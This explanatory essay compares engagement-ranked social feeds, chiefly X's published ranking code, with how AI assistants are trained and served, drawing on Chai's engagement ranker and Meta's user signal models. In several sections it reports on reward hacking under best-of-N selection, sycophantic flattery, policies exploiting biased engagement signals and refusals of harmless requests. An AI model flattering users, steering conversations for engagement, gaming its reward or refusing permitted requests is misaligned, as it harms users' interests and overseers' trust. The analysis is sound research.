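# The engagement-optimized recommender system as a template for AI assistants

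## How an engagement-optimized feed works, and its counterpart in an assistant

A recommender system is software that chooses which few items, from a large stock, to show a particular person. Recommender systems order the posts on Facebook, TikTok and X, pick the next video on YouTube and suggest products on Amazon. On most social media platforms, they sort items by predicted engagement, which is measured user activity such as replies, reactions, time spent and return visits. Arvind Narayanan gives a practical reason for this in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, a 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. A company may want advertising revenue, contented users or a healthier public life, but none of those goals helps a program decide which post to show one person at one moment. Engagement does, because every post that a user taps or scrolls past yields an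 immediate measurement. It serves as a proxy metric, a measurable stand-in for something harder to measure.

A conversational AI assistant writes its answers instead of selecting them from existing content, as a feed does. But the company behind it, like one that runs a feed, has to decide which of many possible outputs a user will see, and it can record users' reactions and use them to change the product. Whether assistants are likely to repeat the problems of feeds depends partly on how similar the two mechanisms are.

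### Finding the candidates

The For You page on X, formerly Twitter, mixes posts from accounts a person follows with posts from strangers. It is a good example because X has published much of the code that builds it, first in January 2026 and then with major updates in May and August. According to the description that X (2026) issued with the May release, when a person opens the page, a server first fetches their recent likes, replies and other actions, along with the list of accounts they follow, and then looks for posts.

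Large recommender systems have long chosen what to show in two steps. In *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*, Covington et al. (2016) described YouTube's recommender as two neural networks. The first handles candidate generation, which narrows the available items to a limited set, and the second ranks that set.

The work is split between two models because running a precise model on every post for every user would take too much computation. Narayanan calculates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, with videos averaging 20 seconds and half of them skipped, leaves a record of more than half a million videos. Across all users there may be about a quadrillion such entries, and a program that tried to match every user with every post would run millions of times slower than an optimized one. A quick, rough model therefore narrows the choices first. On YouTube,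 according to Google's *Recommendation systems overview*, this step, called candidate generation, cuts billions of videos down to hundreds or thousands. A slower, more precise model then examines each of those and selects about ten to display.

X runs several searches at once, and two of them matter most here. A component named Thunder keeps recent posts in memory and returns those from accounts the person follows. Another, Phoenix, finds posts by strangers using a two-tower model. One tower is a neural network that turns the person's history into an embedding, a list of numbers that gives the person a position in an abstract space. The other tower does the same for every post. Phoenix then multiplies the person's list by each post's list, number by number, adds up the results (the dot product), and keeps the posts with the highest totals. Someone who has liked many cooking videos can land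 near cooking posts in this space even if nobody has labelled those posts as cooking.

One request gathers a few thousand posts, according to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an outsider's AI-assisted reading of the August code. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, the person's own posts, posts they have already seen, and posts from accounts or with keywords they have muted. No later stage can bring back posts that the searches miss or the filters discard.

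### Predicting reactions

The remaining posts go to the ranker, a model that scores each one by predicting how the user will react to it. X adapted its ranker from Grok-1, xAI's openly released language model, so the feed now runs on the same kind of neural network (a transformer) as chatbots. For each post, the ranker outputs a separate probability for each of many actions, including ones the poster would welcome (a like, reply, repost, click or follow) and signs of annoyance (tapping "not interested", muting or blocking the author, or reporting the post). X's description from May lists fifteen actions. Machine Learning At Scale, an engineering newsletter, counted 22 in the scoring code of the same release, and JOPR counts about sixty predictions in the August version.

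Facebook's engineers wrote their 2010 ranking formula by hand and built in the assumption that photographs do better than text. Engineers no longer give the ranker such rules. X reports that it has removed every hand-engineered feature and that its model infers relevance from each person's history of engagement. The ranker predicts how a person will react to a post from how similar people reacted to similar posts, and it measures similarity mostly by past behavior.

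The feed's predictions of what any one person will engage with are poor. Narayanan puts the chance that a user engages with a recommended post below 1% on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok. The predictions are useful in aggregate because a small advantage in accuracy, repeated over billions of displays, decides which posts spread.

X's ranker scores each post against the user's history alone, and X's engineers prevent candidate posts from affecting one another's scores. A post therefore gets the same score regardless of which other posts are being ranked, so the server can store the score and reuse it. JOPR found that X keeps up to 750 scored posts for three minutes, which is why a quick refresh often brings back much the same feed.

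### The value model

A list of probabilities is not yet an order. To sort the posts, the system needs one number for each, and it gets that number from the value model, the formula that combines several predicted reactions into one score. The usual form is a weighted sum:

V(user, item) = Σₐ wₐ × p(a | user, item)

Here a runs over the possible actions, p(a | user, item) is the ranker's estimate of the probability that this user will take action a on this item, and wₐ is the weight the company has given that action. If each weight is a number of points, V is the expected number of points from showing the item.

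Suppose that a platform tracks three actions and gives a like a weight of 1, a comment 5 and a hide −20. The ranker gives post A a probability of 0.10 for a like, 0.01 for a comment and 0.001 for a hide. For post B the figures are 0.05, 0.03 and 0.002. Then:

- V(A) = 1 × 0.10 + 5 × 0.01 − 20 × 0.001 = 0.10 + 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.13
- V(B) = 1 × 0.05 + 5 × 0.03 − 20 × 0.002 = 0.05 + 0.15 − 0.04 = 0.16

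Post B comes first, although it draws half as many likes and twice as many hides, because it draws three times the comments. Now let an engineer cut the comment weight from 5 to 2:

- V(A) = 0.10 + 0.02 − 0.02 = 0.10
- V(B) = 0.05 + 0.06 − 0.04 = 0.07

Post A now ranks first, although the posts, the user and the ranker's predictions are all the same. Better predictions could not have settled which order is right, because both orders are based on the same predictions. The order depends on the weights, which people at the company set.

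The weights that X published in August 2026 vary widely by action. Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, lists about 20 for copying a post's link, 5 each for a reply, a quote and a share by direct message, 4 for following the author, 1 for a repost, 0.5 for a like and −234 for a report.

JOPR explains that each of these weights multiplies the predicted probability that a particular viewer will take the action, and that the formula contains no count of past likes or reports. Hutchinson presents the weights as points per action, which makes them sound like such a count, and many users wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5). Rare actions need large weights to have a noticeable effect on the score. If the predicted chance of a report is one in ten thousand, the report term subtracts 0.0234 from the score, about as much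 as a 4.7% chance of a like would add.

X also uses weights more selectively, in effect favoring conversation between friends. When two people follow each other, X adds 15 to the reply weight for each other's original posts, raising it from 5 to 20. A friend's post with a 2% predicted chance of a reply therefore gains 0.30 points, while one that nobody is likely to answer gains almost nothing.

Companies often revise these weights. Facebook once weighted a reshare 30 times as heavily as a like, then cut the reshare weight to 1.5 in 2020 after finding that viral posts were more likely to contain misinformation. At X, the penalty for a predicted "not interested" went from −43.2 in August 2026 to −55.72 in a release after 24 November, and the weight of a like rose to 0.708, according to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*. The newer values come only from its author, Mick, an X user who goes through each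 release with an AI model's help.

Mick also describes a fix to the formula. Because a high reply weight rewards posts that fish for replies, X now labels such posts and says it gives them no credit for predicted replies. One switch for this rule is missing from the public code, and Mick could not confirm that X has turned it on.

A value model can also have a single term. According to *Deep Neural Networks for Youtube Recommendations (Paper Summary)* (2017), YouTube ranked videos by expected watch time per display because ranking by clicks had favored deceptive videos that people did not finish. A video with a 10% chance of being clicked and one minute of expected viewing after a click would score 0.1 minutes. A video with a 4% chance and eight minutes would score 0.32 minutes and rank higher.

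### Re-ranking and display

Sorting by V alone makes a feed repetitive. If a person often reacts to one prolific poster, all of that poster's posts will score well and fill most of the top of the feed. Platforms therefore adjust the scores before setting the final order, a stage called re-ranking.

JOPR gives the figures X uses to adjust posts' scores. An author's first post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third 43.75% and the fourth about 34%, with a floor of 25%. (These numbers fit the rule 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ᵏ, where k is the number of the author's earlier posts in the ranking.) Posts from accounts the person doesn't follow keep 75% of their score, as do replies and reposts from accounts the person follows, so original posts from followed accounts have an advantage. X also penalizes posts that closely resemble one another.

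X can deliberately override its predictions to lift a little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around fifteenth or sixteenth place. The ranker has little data on such a post, and showing it to some people provides more. Every recommender has to balance safe choices against informative ones, and Narayanan singles out TikTok for its emphasis on exploration.

The server then selects 50 posts and shows 35. The extra 15 replace any that a final visibility check removes for spam, violence or similar reasons. This check is stricter for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so a post can reach its author's followers and no one else. Finally, the server adds advertisements, a box of accounts to follow in the sixth slot and sometimes a survey in the twelfth.

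### Logging and retraining

As a person scrolls, the platform records which posts appeared, in what order, and what the person did with each. These records train the next version of the ranker. Given the person's history and a post, the model predicts the probability of each action, and training adjusts the model so that its predictions better match what the person did. Engineers have to correct for position, because people pay more attention to posts at the top. Engineers also lack data on how people would have reacted to posts that the previous ranker never showed them.

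Most of this evidence is implicit, meaning it comes from what people do rather than from opinions they give. YouTube had thumbs ratings and surveys in 2016, but its engineers trained on completed views because they had far more of them. Narayanan objects that quick, low-effort actions capture impulse better than judgment. A person may swipe past a doctor's reminder about flu shots and linger on an angry video they later regret watching, and the system will record the video as a success.

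Retraining changes the ranker, but platforms rely on A/B tests to choose the weights in the value model and to decide whether a new ranker goes live. These tests randomly assign users to two versions of a product and compare their behavior. YouTube's engineers, for example, judged changes by watch time in such tests.

Published code only partly explains a feed's behavior, because so much of that behavior comes from training on logs. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* made this point about the 2023 release, which left out the trained models and the data behind them that determine how tweets rank. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reported similar complaints from researchers about the January 2026 release. X has since added a miniature trained version of its ranker and the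 weights. An outsider can now recompute a score from a set of predictions, but still cannot reproduce the full model's predictions about a real user.

### How a company makes and serves an assistant

An assistant begins as a language model, a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. In pretraining, developers run the network on an enormous body of writing and adjust it to give the actual next token a higher probability. The model can then continue almost any text, but it doesn't reliably answer questions. It may follow a question with more questions, as a list on a web page might.

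Fine-tuning trains the model to answer requests. Developers collect requests paired with good responses, written by people or other models, and continue next-token training on these pairs.

Example answers are costly, and people often find it easier to recognize a good response than to write one. So developers also collect judgments. They draw two responses to the same request and ask a person, or another model, which is better. From many such comparisons they fit a reward model, a model that scores an assistant's response. A common version turns the difference between two scores into a probability of winning:

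P(y beats y′ | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y) − r(x, y′)]))

In this formula, x is the request, y and y′ are the two responses, and r is the reward model's score. Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and if y scores 2 points higher, it should be preferred about 88% of the time. Training fits the scores to the recorded judgments as closely as possible.

Reinforcement learning then puts the scores to use. The language model, which researchers call the policy when they speak of it as the thing being trained, writes responses to many requests. The reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring kinds of response become more likely. Developers often add a penalty for straying far from the starting model, so that the policy maximizes

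E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

where E stands for the average over requests and responses, KL measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets the price of moving. The penalty exists because a reward model is itself only an estimate, and a policy under enough pressure will find responses that score well without being good. In mathematics and programming an automatic check, such as whether the code passes its tests, can take the reward model's place.

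When a user sends a message, the company's server combines it with the earlier conversation and a system prompt, a block of standing instructions that the company wrote and users usually do not see. In a process called sampling, the policy computes probabilities for the next token, and the server draws one at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until the response is complete. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draws favor the most likely tokens. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 0.94 and 0.06, while a temperature above 1 brings them closer together.

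The reward model most closely resembles the feed's ranker, though how much depends on what the developer trains it on. Raters judge which response is better, whereas a feed's ranker predicts what users will do. If the developer trains the reward model on user signals (user behavior treated as feedback, such as a thumbs-up, a heart reaction or a further message), it also predicts behavior. It can then predict whether a response will get a thumbs-up, much as the ranker predicts whether a post will get a like.

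The parts also run at different times. X's ranker and value model run while the user waits, so an engineer can edit one weight in a configuration file and see the next feeds reordered. An assistant's reward model is normally used in training, before the user arrives, and the user sees only the one response the policy writes. To change the balance of rewards, the company has to retrain the policy, and the change then affects every conversation the policy has, including kinds that the reward model never scored. Rewriting the system prompt is faster, but the policy may follow its instructions imperfectly, and a prompt has no exact weight to set.

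A company can make an assistant work more like a feed by using best-of-N selection. The model generates N candidate responses, a scoring model ranks them while the user waits, and the server shows the highest-rated one. This takes roughly N times as much compute as generating a single response.

The table pairs the parts by function and gives the time at which the assistant's part does its work.

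| Layer of the feed | Counterpart in an assistant | When the counterpart acts |
|---|---|---|
| User context: recent actions and followed accounts | System prompt, conversation so far, any stored facts about the user | At the moment of response |
| Candidate generation: a search that cuts billions of items to a few thousand | The policy, whose probabilities make some responses likely and others nearly impossible | Training shapes the probabilities; sampling draws from them at the moment of response |
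| Ranker: predicted probability of each reaction | Reward model, or a model that predicts user signals | In training; also at the moment of response under best-of-N selection |
| Value model: weighted sum of predicted reactions | The formula that combines several reward scores, for example for helpfulness, safety and user approval | In training; also at the moment of response under best-of-N selection |
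| Re-ranking and visibility checks | System prompt rules and separate filters that block or replace a response | At the moment of response |
| Display: a list of some 35 posts | Usually a single response | At the moment of response |
| Logging: views, taps, time spent | Stored conversations, ratings, further messages, return visits | Collected after each response, for use in later training |
| Retraining the ranker on new logs | Fitting a new reward model and training the policy again | In training |
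| A/B tests of weights and models | A/B tests of new policies and system prompts | Between product versions |

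## Candidate generation: where an assistant's possible responses come from

A feed's candidates are posts that already exist. An assistant's are all the texts that its policy, the language model behind it, might write in reply. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens each, and the policy narrows them down by giving almost every one a probability near zero. The probability of a whole response y to an input x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

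P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The input x includes the system prompt, the conversation so far and any text that the company's software adds. A company can change which responses are likely by changing this input or using a different model. It can also draw several responses instead of one.

### Repeated sampling

Because sampling is random, drawing more responses makes rare ones more likely to appear. If a kind of response has probability p on each draw, the chance of getting it at least once in N draws is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. Suppose a user describes a business plan and the model has a 2% chance of advising them to drop it. Ten draws will include that advice 18% of the time, and a hundred draws will include it 87% of the time. A reply with a one-in-a-million probability will appear in only about one of every 10,000 sets of a hundred draws.

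Users normally see one sampled response, and get another if they ask the assistant to regenerate it. Companies also sample several responses to the same prompt, either to show the one that scores best (best-of-N selection) or to collect comparisons for training. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta collected such comparisons for the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators compared pairs of responses. Some were sampled from a pool of models, and others came from using expert-designed prompts to have a model rewrite a response. Rewriting can produce replies that plain sampling seldom would.

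ChatGPT also has a feature that seems to work more like a feed, in that it appears to pick answers from a prepared stock. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), since April 2026 ChatGPT has given "fast answers" to common factual questions when it has a high-confidence answer ready. These answers don't use the user's past chats or memory.

### Routing among models

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 in ChatGPT as a group of models with a router that chose which one would answer. OpenAI said at the time that a fast model answered most questions, and a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers, handled the harder ones. The router based its choice on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and any explicit request, such as "think hard about this". Once a user reached a usage limit, smaller versions of the models answered instead.

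OpenAI kept training the router on signals that included when users switched models, how often they preferred a response, and measured correctness. For example, if a user switched by hand from the fast model to the reasoning model, that was evidence that the router had chosen badly. Like a feed's ranker, the router learned from past behavior which option to give a user, although its options were models and not finished responses. Measured correctness has no equivalent among the reactions that X predicts. OpenAI's description doesn't say how the signals were weighted, so it is unclear whether correct answers or popular ones counted for more.

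Many users disliked the result. Fortune (2025) reported that many critics blamed the router for poor answers. It also reported that people had assumed GPT-5 was a single model, when some of the models behind the router were weaker and cheaper than others. Five days after the launch, OpenAI let users choose between Auto, in which the router picked the model, and two fixed settings, Fast and Thinking.

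Over the next year OpenAI withdrew the router in stages. In December 2025 it ended automatic switching to the reasoning model on ChatGPT's free plan and on Go, its cheapest subscription. OpenAI said the change was meant to maximize choice, since users could still select reasoning themselves. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* noted that the new default was the fastest and cheapest model of its series, and argued that OpenAI should instead have taught users that slower answers are often better.

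Subscribers to the more expensive Plus and Pro plans kept automatic switching for longer. OpenAI made it an optional setting in March 2026 and retired it for these subscribers on September 14, 2026. ChatGPT can still switch models automatically for safety reasons, as it did in 2025, when the router sent conversations that showed signs of acute distress to reasoning models.

The models now do part of the router's job. GPT-5's system card, a safety document that accompanied the release, had already said that OpenAI planned to integrate the separate capabilities into one model. GPT-5.1 Instant, released in November 2025, could do some reasoning of its own on harder questions. Users control the rest through a menu of reasoning levels, but their collective behavior still affects the defaults. In January 2026, OpenAI shortened the standard thinking time for GPT-5.2 because it had observed users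 preferred faster responses.

### Memory and search results

Two people can send ChatGPT the same message and get different answers from the same model, because the software adds different information to the input. ChatGPT's first memory feature, introduced in April 2024, mostly saved details when a user gave a clear cue, such as asking it to remember a trip. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes the system that began to replace it in June 2026. A background process goes through past conversations and keeps a summary of the user up to date. If someone said they were going to Singapore in July, the process later changes the note to say they went.

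In one of OpenAI's demonstrations, a user asks what they need to buy for automatic flash exposure with their underwater camera. Without memory, ChatGPT lists types of equipment and leaves the user to check what fits. With memory, it recommends a particular trigger based on the camera, housing and flashes the user has mentioned before. Adding notes about this equipment to the model's input makes that product's name far more probable. X's ranker, by contrast, uses a person's history only to score existing posts.

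OpenAI tests the system with prompts that call for a fact about the user and scores the model on whether it uses the fact correctly. This test measures recall, so it can't show whether people make better decisions when answers are more personal.

ChatGPT also has to choose among memories. In October 2025 OpenAI began to prioritize saved details by factors including how recent they are and how often the user talks about the topic. A topic that comes up often could stay prominent in memory, shape later answers and so come up again. This loop is an inference from the rule, and OpenAI's notes contain no evidence on whether it happens. Users can change the priorities or turn memory off. Since May 2026 they can also see which memories and past chats helped personalize a response, though OpenAI warns that the list may be incomplete. According to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal*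 (2026), the changes OpenAI made that month could increase people's reliance on ChatGPT.

Search results enter the input in much the same way. The software finds web pages, files or products, and the model uses them to write its answer. This part of an assistant does have ordinary candidate generation, and some of the ranking rules would suit a feed. OpenAI said in September 2025 that when several merchants sell a product, ChatGPT ranks them by factors such as price, quality, stock and whether the user can pay inside the chat. In August 2026, OpenAI began to favor plugins that people keep using after they install them. Plugins connect ChatGPT to other services, and their continued use is a form of retention, the share of users still active a set time after they started.

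### Suggested follow-ups

Assistants also suggest what a user might ask next, often at the end of a response. In March 2026 OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to reduce what it called teaser-style phrasing, and gave "You'll never believe…" as one example. In May it said that the next default model asked fewer unnecessary follow-up questions. The teasers resemble headlines written to attract clicks, but OpenAI didn't say how the model came to write them. They may have come from training on user reactions, from pretraining text or from somewhere else.

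Other suggestions appear outside the response. Since August 2026, some paying users have seen ideas on ChatGPT's home page that draw on their past conversations and connected tools. In October OpenAI began testing a feature in Codex, its programming assistant, that predicts the user's next message and places it in the message box. The feature is on by default, and the user presses Tab to accept the text and can edit it before sending.

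A feature like this generates candidates for the user's next message, so further messages are harder to interpret as a signal from the user. Someone who sends a suggested message has continued the conversation, but in words the software wrote. A company that counted every further message as a success could raise the count by improving its suggestions without changing its answers.

### Messages and items nobody asked for

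Until recently, an assistant produced output only after a user wrote to it. Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's applications business, argues in *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI* that the real breakthrough will come when assistants understand people's goals and help without waiting for a prompt.

OpenAI's first large step in this direction was ChatGPT Pulse, which it released to Pro subscribers in September 2025. *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that ChatGPT did research overnight and presented the results the next day as illustrated cards. It chose topics based on its memory of the user, their chat history and direct feedback, and their Gmail and Google Calendar if connected. Safety checks then screened the topics. Users could rate cards with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or tap "curate" to request subjects for later editions.

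Pulse was much like a feed, but each day's set was finite and ended with a message that there was no more. OpenAI said it had designed Pulse to work for people, not to keep them scrolling. The feedback it described was mostly explicit, whereas feeds rely mainly on what people do. OpenAI also said in the announcement that Pulse would improve as it learned from "real use", but didn't specify which behavior counted.

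Pulse lasted less than a year. In June 2026 OpenAI announced that it was closing Pulse and moving proactive updates into scheduled tasks, which users set up themselves. Users could still get a daily briefing by asking ChatGPT to schedule one. Some scheduled tasks monitor the web or connected apps for a subject the user picks, and notify the user only when the model identifies a development worth reporting.

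Personal agents have since taken more initiative. OpenAI introduced Dots in September 2026, and *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that it was extended to Plus subscribers on December 2. A user gives a dot a goal, connects apps and sets what it may do on its own. The dot can then monitor ongoing work and suggest or complete the next steps while the user is away, according to *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026). In late October, OpenAI began letting some subscribers receive text messages that their dot initiates. OpenAI says these messages contain updates that "may be relevant" to the user, and gives no further criterion.

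Dots compete with Muse, Meta's personal agent. Parvez (2026), in *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse*, found that both can draw on emails, logins and calendar events, and that some agents can also report phone notifications. This access determines what an agent could bring up, but it doesn't show how the agent decides which emails deserve a message. X's published weights make that kind of decision visible for a feed.

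### Images as a new kind of candidate

Meta has measured the effect of giving a chatbot a new kind of response. Nie and colleagues added image generation to Meta's AI characters in two steps. In the ninth version of the model, users could ask for an image. Meta trained the tenth version to also add images unasked where they would enrich the conversation. The training examples were ones on which several annotators agreed both that an image suited that point in the conversation and that the image prompt captured the context.

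Adding images on request raised engagement breadth by 1.7% over a text-only version in a seven-day A/B test. Breadth is the average share of periods in the test week in which a user engaged at all. The gain is relative, so a share of 40% would rise to about 40.7%. The tenth version gained a further 2.1% over the ninth. Nie and colleagues attribute that gain mainly to unrequested images, but the version included other improvements, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the images. Breadth also doesn't measure whether users were glad to get pictures they hadn't asked for.

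General assistants now make similar choices. Since October 2026, ChatGPT has been able to choose whether to answer a question with plain text, a diagram or an interactive tool such as a calculator. OpenAI presents this as a way to fit the answer to the question and reports no engagement figures for it.

### Why the pool is not neutral

Training makes some responses more likely than others before a company ranks any of them. One method is rejection sampling, which Nie and colleagues used at Meta. For each message in a sample of user conversations, the system picks a suitable model, draws several responses from it and scores them with a reward model. If the best response passes a threshold, the system adds it to the examples used to fine-tune the next version.

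Suppose 20% of a model's replies contain an emoji, the system draws four replies per message, and the reward model always scores a reply with an emoji highest. At least one of the four will contain an emoji 59% of the time (1 − 0.8⁴), so 59% of the chosen examples will contain one. If the next version reproduces that share, a second round raises it to 97%. Real reward models have weaker biases than this, and developers mix in other training data, but even a slight bias can build up over repeated rounds.

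Over the fifteen versions of Meta's model, the share of replies with emojis more than tripled, peaking in the eleventh and twelfth versions. Meta then adjusted its annotator guidelines and training data to reduce emoji use. The share of replies with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%. The rate at which the model refused harmless requests from real users fell from over 20% to under 5%, which was plainly useful. These figures reflect the whole training process, so they don't show how much rejection sampling contributed.

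Creators on a social network also see what the feed rewards and write more of it, which is why X now labels posts that fish for replies. But creators adapt one at a time and for their own reasons, and some ignore the feed altogether. A single policy generates all of an assistant's responses, so retraining it changes every conversation at once. If training has made blunt advice very rare, drawing ten responses and ranking them will seldom bring it back, because the ten will rarely include a blunt one.

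## Ranking: predicting how a user will react to a response

Once a company has several candidate responses to a message, it can use a ranker to choose among them, as a feed does with posts. To train the ranker, the company needs many past responses and a record of how users reacted to each.

### The Chai experiment

Chai Research runs an app on which people chat with bots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) describe using a ranker to make these conversations longer and bring users back more often. Their chatbot was a version of GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), fine-tuned on novels because training on ordinary dialogue had led to bland replies.

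Paying people to judge responses would have been slow and expensive, so the researchers took labels from the app's logs. One label recorded whether the user kept talking after a response. Another recorded whether the user pressed a button to get a different response, which counted against the original. The app also asked users to rate 5% of responses from one to four stars.

Irvine and colleagues used these labels to train reward models built on GPT-2, an older and smaller language model. The smallest version had 124 million parameters, about a fiftieth as many as the chatbot. For each message, GPT-J generated four responses, the reward model scored them, and the app showed the highest-scoring one.

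The researchers then ran A/B tests against the same chatbot without a reward model. To measure retention, they split new users into groups of at least 10,000 and tracked who came back over the next thirty days. They report conversations up to 70% longer and retention more than 30% higher. The 70% figure appears only in the abstract. The largest gain in the detailed results is 54%, and part of that came from switching to a different version of GPT-J.

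One thirty-day test compared three reward models that differed only in what they predicted.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for another response | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Ranking responses by how likely users were to continue the conversation lengthened conversations the most but raised retention the least. Ranking by how likely users were to accept the response raised retention about twice as much, though it barely lengthened conversations. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points either way, so the difference between 12.1% and 24.7% is probably real, but the difference between 24.7% and 30.3% could be chance.

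Star ratings were less useful. Users gave four stars 84% of the time. A reward model that predicted four-star ratings had no clear effect on conversation length, but one that predicted three stars or more lengthened conversations by 9.8%. Irvine and colleagues concluded that a ranker should concentrate on avoiding bad responses rather than finding the best ones.

Training on ten times as much data added about 11 percentage points to the gain in length, while making the reward model ten times larger added about 5. On these figures, a company with many users and a small ranker could do better than one with few users and a large ranker.

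The length figures exclude every conversation of more than 100 messages. On one day in October 2022, half of the conversations on Chai had ten messages or fewer, but 1.2% had more than 500 and 0.1% had more than 5,000. Excluding the long conversations made statistical sense, because a few huge ones could have skewed the average. But the exclusion also means the results don't show how the ranker affected the longest conversations, where overuse would be most worrying.

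Irvine and colleagues never trained GPT-J on the engagement reward, so all the gains from the ranker came from choosing among responses that GPT-J could already write. A company can therefore steer a model toward engagement even if nobody trained it for that. An auditor who examined only the model's weights and training data would miss this, because the steering happens in the software that serves the responses. The ranker also increased conversation length by a similar amount on another version of GPT-J, which different people had fine-tuned, so a company could add such a ranker to a model it did not build.

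### How far selection can shift a model

Choosing the highest-scoring of four responses can greatly change what users see. Suppose we order all the responses a model might give to a message by the ranker's score. A single random draw comes from the top quarter 25% of the time. The best of four draws comes from the top quarter unless all four miss it, which happens 32% of the time (0.75⁴), so users see a top-quarter response 68% of the time. They see a bottom-quarter response only 0.4% of the time, because all four draws would have to come from there.

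The total change in the model's output can be measured as a KL divergence, the same quantity that developers use to limit how far reinforcement learning moves a policy. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that

KL(best-of-N ‖ original model) ≤ log N − (N − 1)/N

Using the natural logarithm, the limit for N = 4 is 1.39 − 0.75, or 0.64 nats. Selection therefore makes the responses users see at most 1.9 times as likely as before, on average (geometric mean). No single response can become more than four times as likely, since it has only four chances to be drawn.

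Researchers had often treated this formula as exact, but Beirami and colleagues showed that it is an upper limit. For example, suppose a model has two possible responses and gives each half the time. The best of four samples is then the higher-scoring response in 15 cases out of 16, and the shift is 0.46 nats. The formula is close to exact when N is small and the model rarely repeats a response, as with most long replies.

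Beirami and colleagues also showed that, by the ranker's own scores, a response selected from N draws can beat an unselected one at most N/(N + 1) of the time. That limit is 80% for four draws and 94% for sixteen. Sixteen draws take four times as much computation as four, but the limit on the shift less than triples, to 1.84 nats.

These limits apply to a single response. In a conversation, each response becomes part of the input for the next, and the limits add up. Over ten replies, best-of-four selection can shift the conversation by as much as 6.4 nats.

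At Chai, conversations kept getting longer as the number of draws rose, and were 13.6% longer with sixteen draws than with four. Irvine and colleagues stayed with four because more draws cost more to generate and can slow the reply. When they delayed replies by one second, conversations became 3% shorter.

Drawing more responses can also make the chosen one worse. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, first rose and then fell as more responses were drawn. More draws make it more likely that one will score well because of a flaw in the scorer. This is reward hacking, raising a score by exploiting how it is measured, and it requires no training of the policy. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which such a decline is inevitable.

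Math problems have correct answers, so the decline is easy to detect. Chai judged its ranker mostly by conversation length, which is close to what the ranker was trained to predict. If responses had become worse in ways that kept people talking, the change would have looked like an improvement in Chai's length figures.

### Meta's user signal models

Meta built similar predictors for the AI characters on its apps. Nie and colleagues call them user signal models. Each one predicts the probability of a single user action. Meta tried five:

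- p(continue), that the user replies within ten minutes
- p(thumb up) and p(thumb down), that the user reacts with one of these emojis
- p(love), that the user reacts with a heart
- p(feedback), that the user writes a comment on the response.

Meta relied mainly on a preference model trained on annotators' comparisons for reward, rather than on these user signal models, because it could control the quality of the comparisons, while the user signals remained noisy even after heavy filtering. In a small study, p(continue) and p(thumb up) mostly agreed with the preference model about which versions of the chatbot were better. But Nie and colleagues judged user signal models unsuitable for direct use in reinforcement learning because they had found four biases that a policy could exploit.

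The first problem is delayed feedback. Suppose someone asks a character for help planning a trip, and it asks where they want to go before it suggests an itinerary. Users often give a thumbs-up to the itinerary but not to the question. A model trained on these reactions gives clarifying questions low scores and favors wordy answers, even when a question would have led to a better answer.

Nie and colleagues also describe an ending bias. People tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when thanks, good wishes and flattery are common. The signal model can then attribute the thumbs-up to the flattery. Nie and colleagues compare this to the sycophancy OpenAI had found in ChatGPT, a tendency to please users at the expense of accuracy or the users' own interests.

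Another problem is that the ratio of positive to negative reactions varies widely between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation. If users react positively to 10% of responses in one use and 2% in another, a signal model can make fairly accurate predictions by recognizing the use, without judging the response. A policy trained on its scores might then learn to steer conversations toward the use with more positive reactions.

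The last bias is confounding by earlier turns. Someone who has enjoyed a conversation so far may react warmly to a mediocre reply. Nie and colleagues found that the models' predictions depended too much on how satisfied the user had seemed earlier and too little on the quality of the latest response.

Meta instead used p(continue) and p(thumb up) as additional scores when it picked training examples by rejection sampling. Reinforcement learning can move a policy far toward responses that exploit a flaw in the score, whereas each round of rejection sampling can only choose among responses that existing models produce. Meta then fine-tuned the policy on the chosen examples, so its chatbot, unlike Chai's, had some engagement feedback trained into its weights.

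Meta also began to treat very high scores as a warning. In 70.7% of comparisons, a reward model trained on user traffic had rated the twelfth version's responses above its predecessor's, but the new version did not raise engagement in its launch test. Nie and colleagues now aim to keep that share below 65%.

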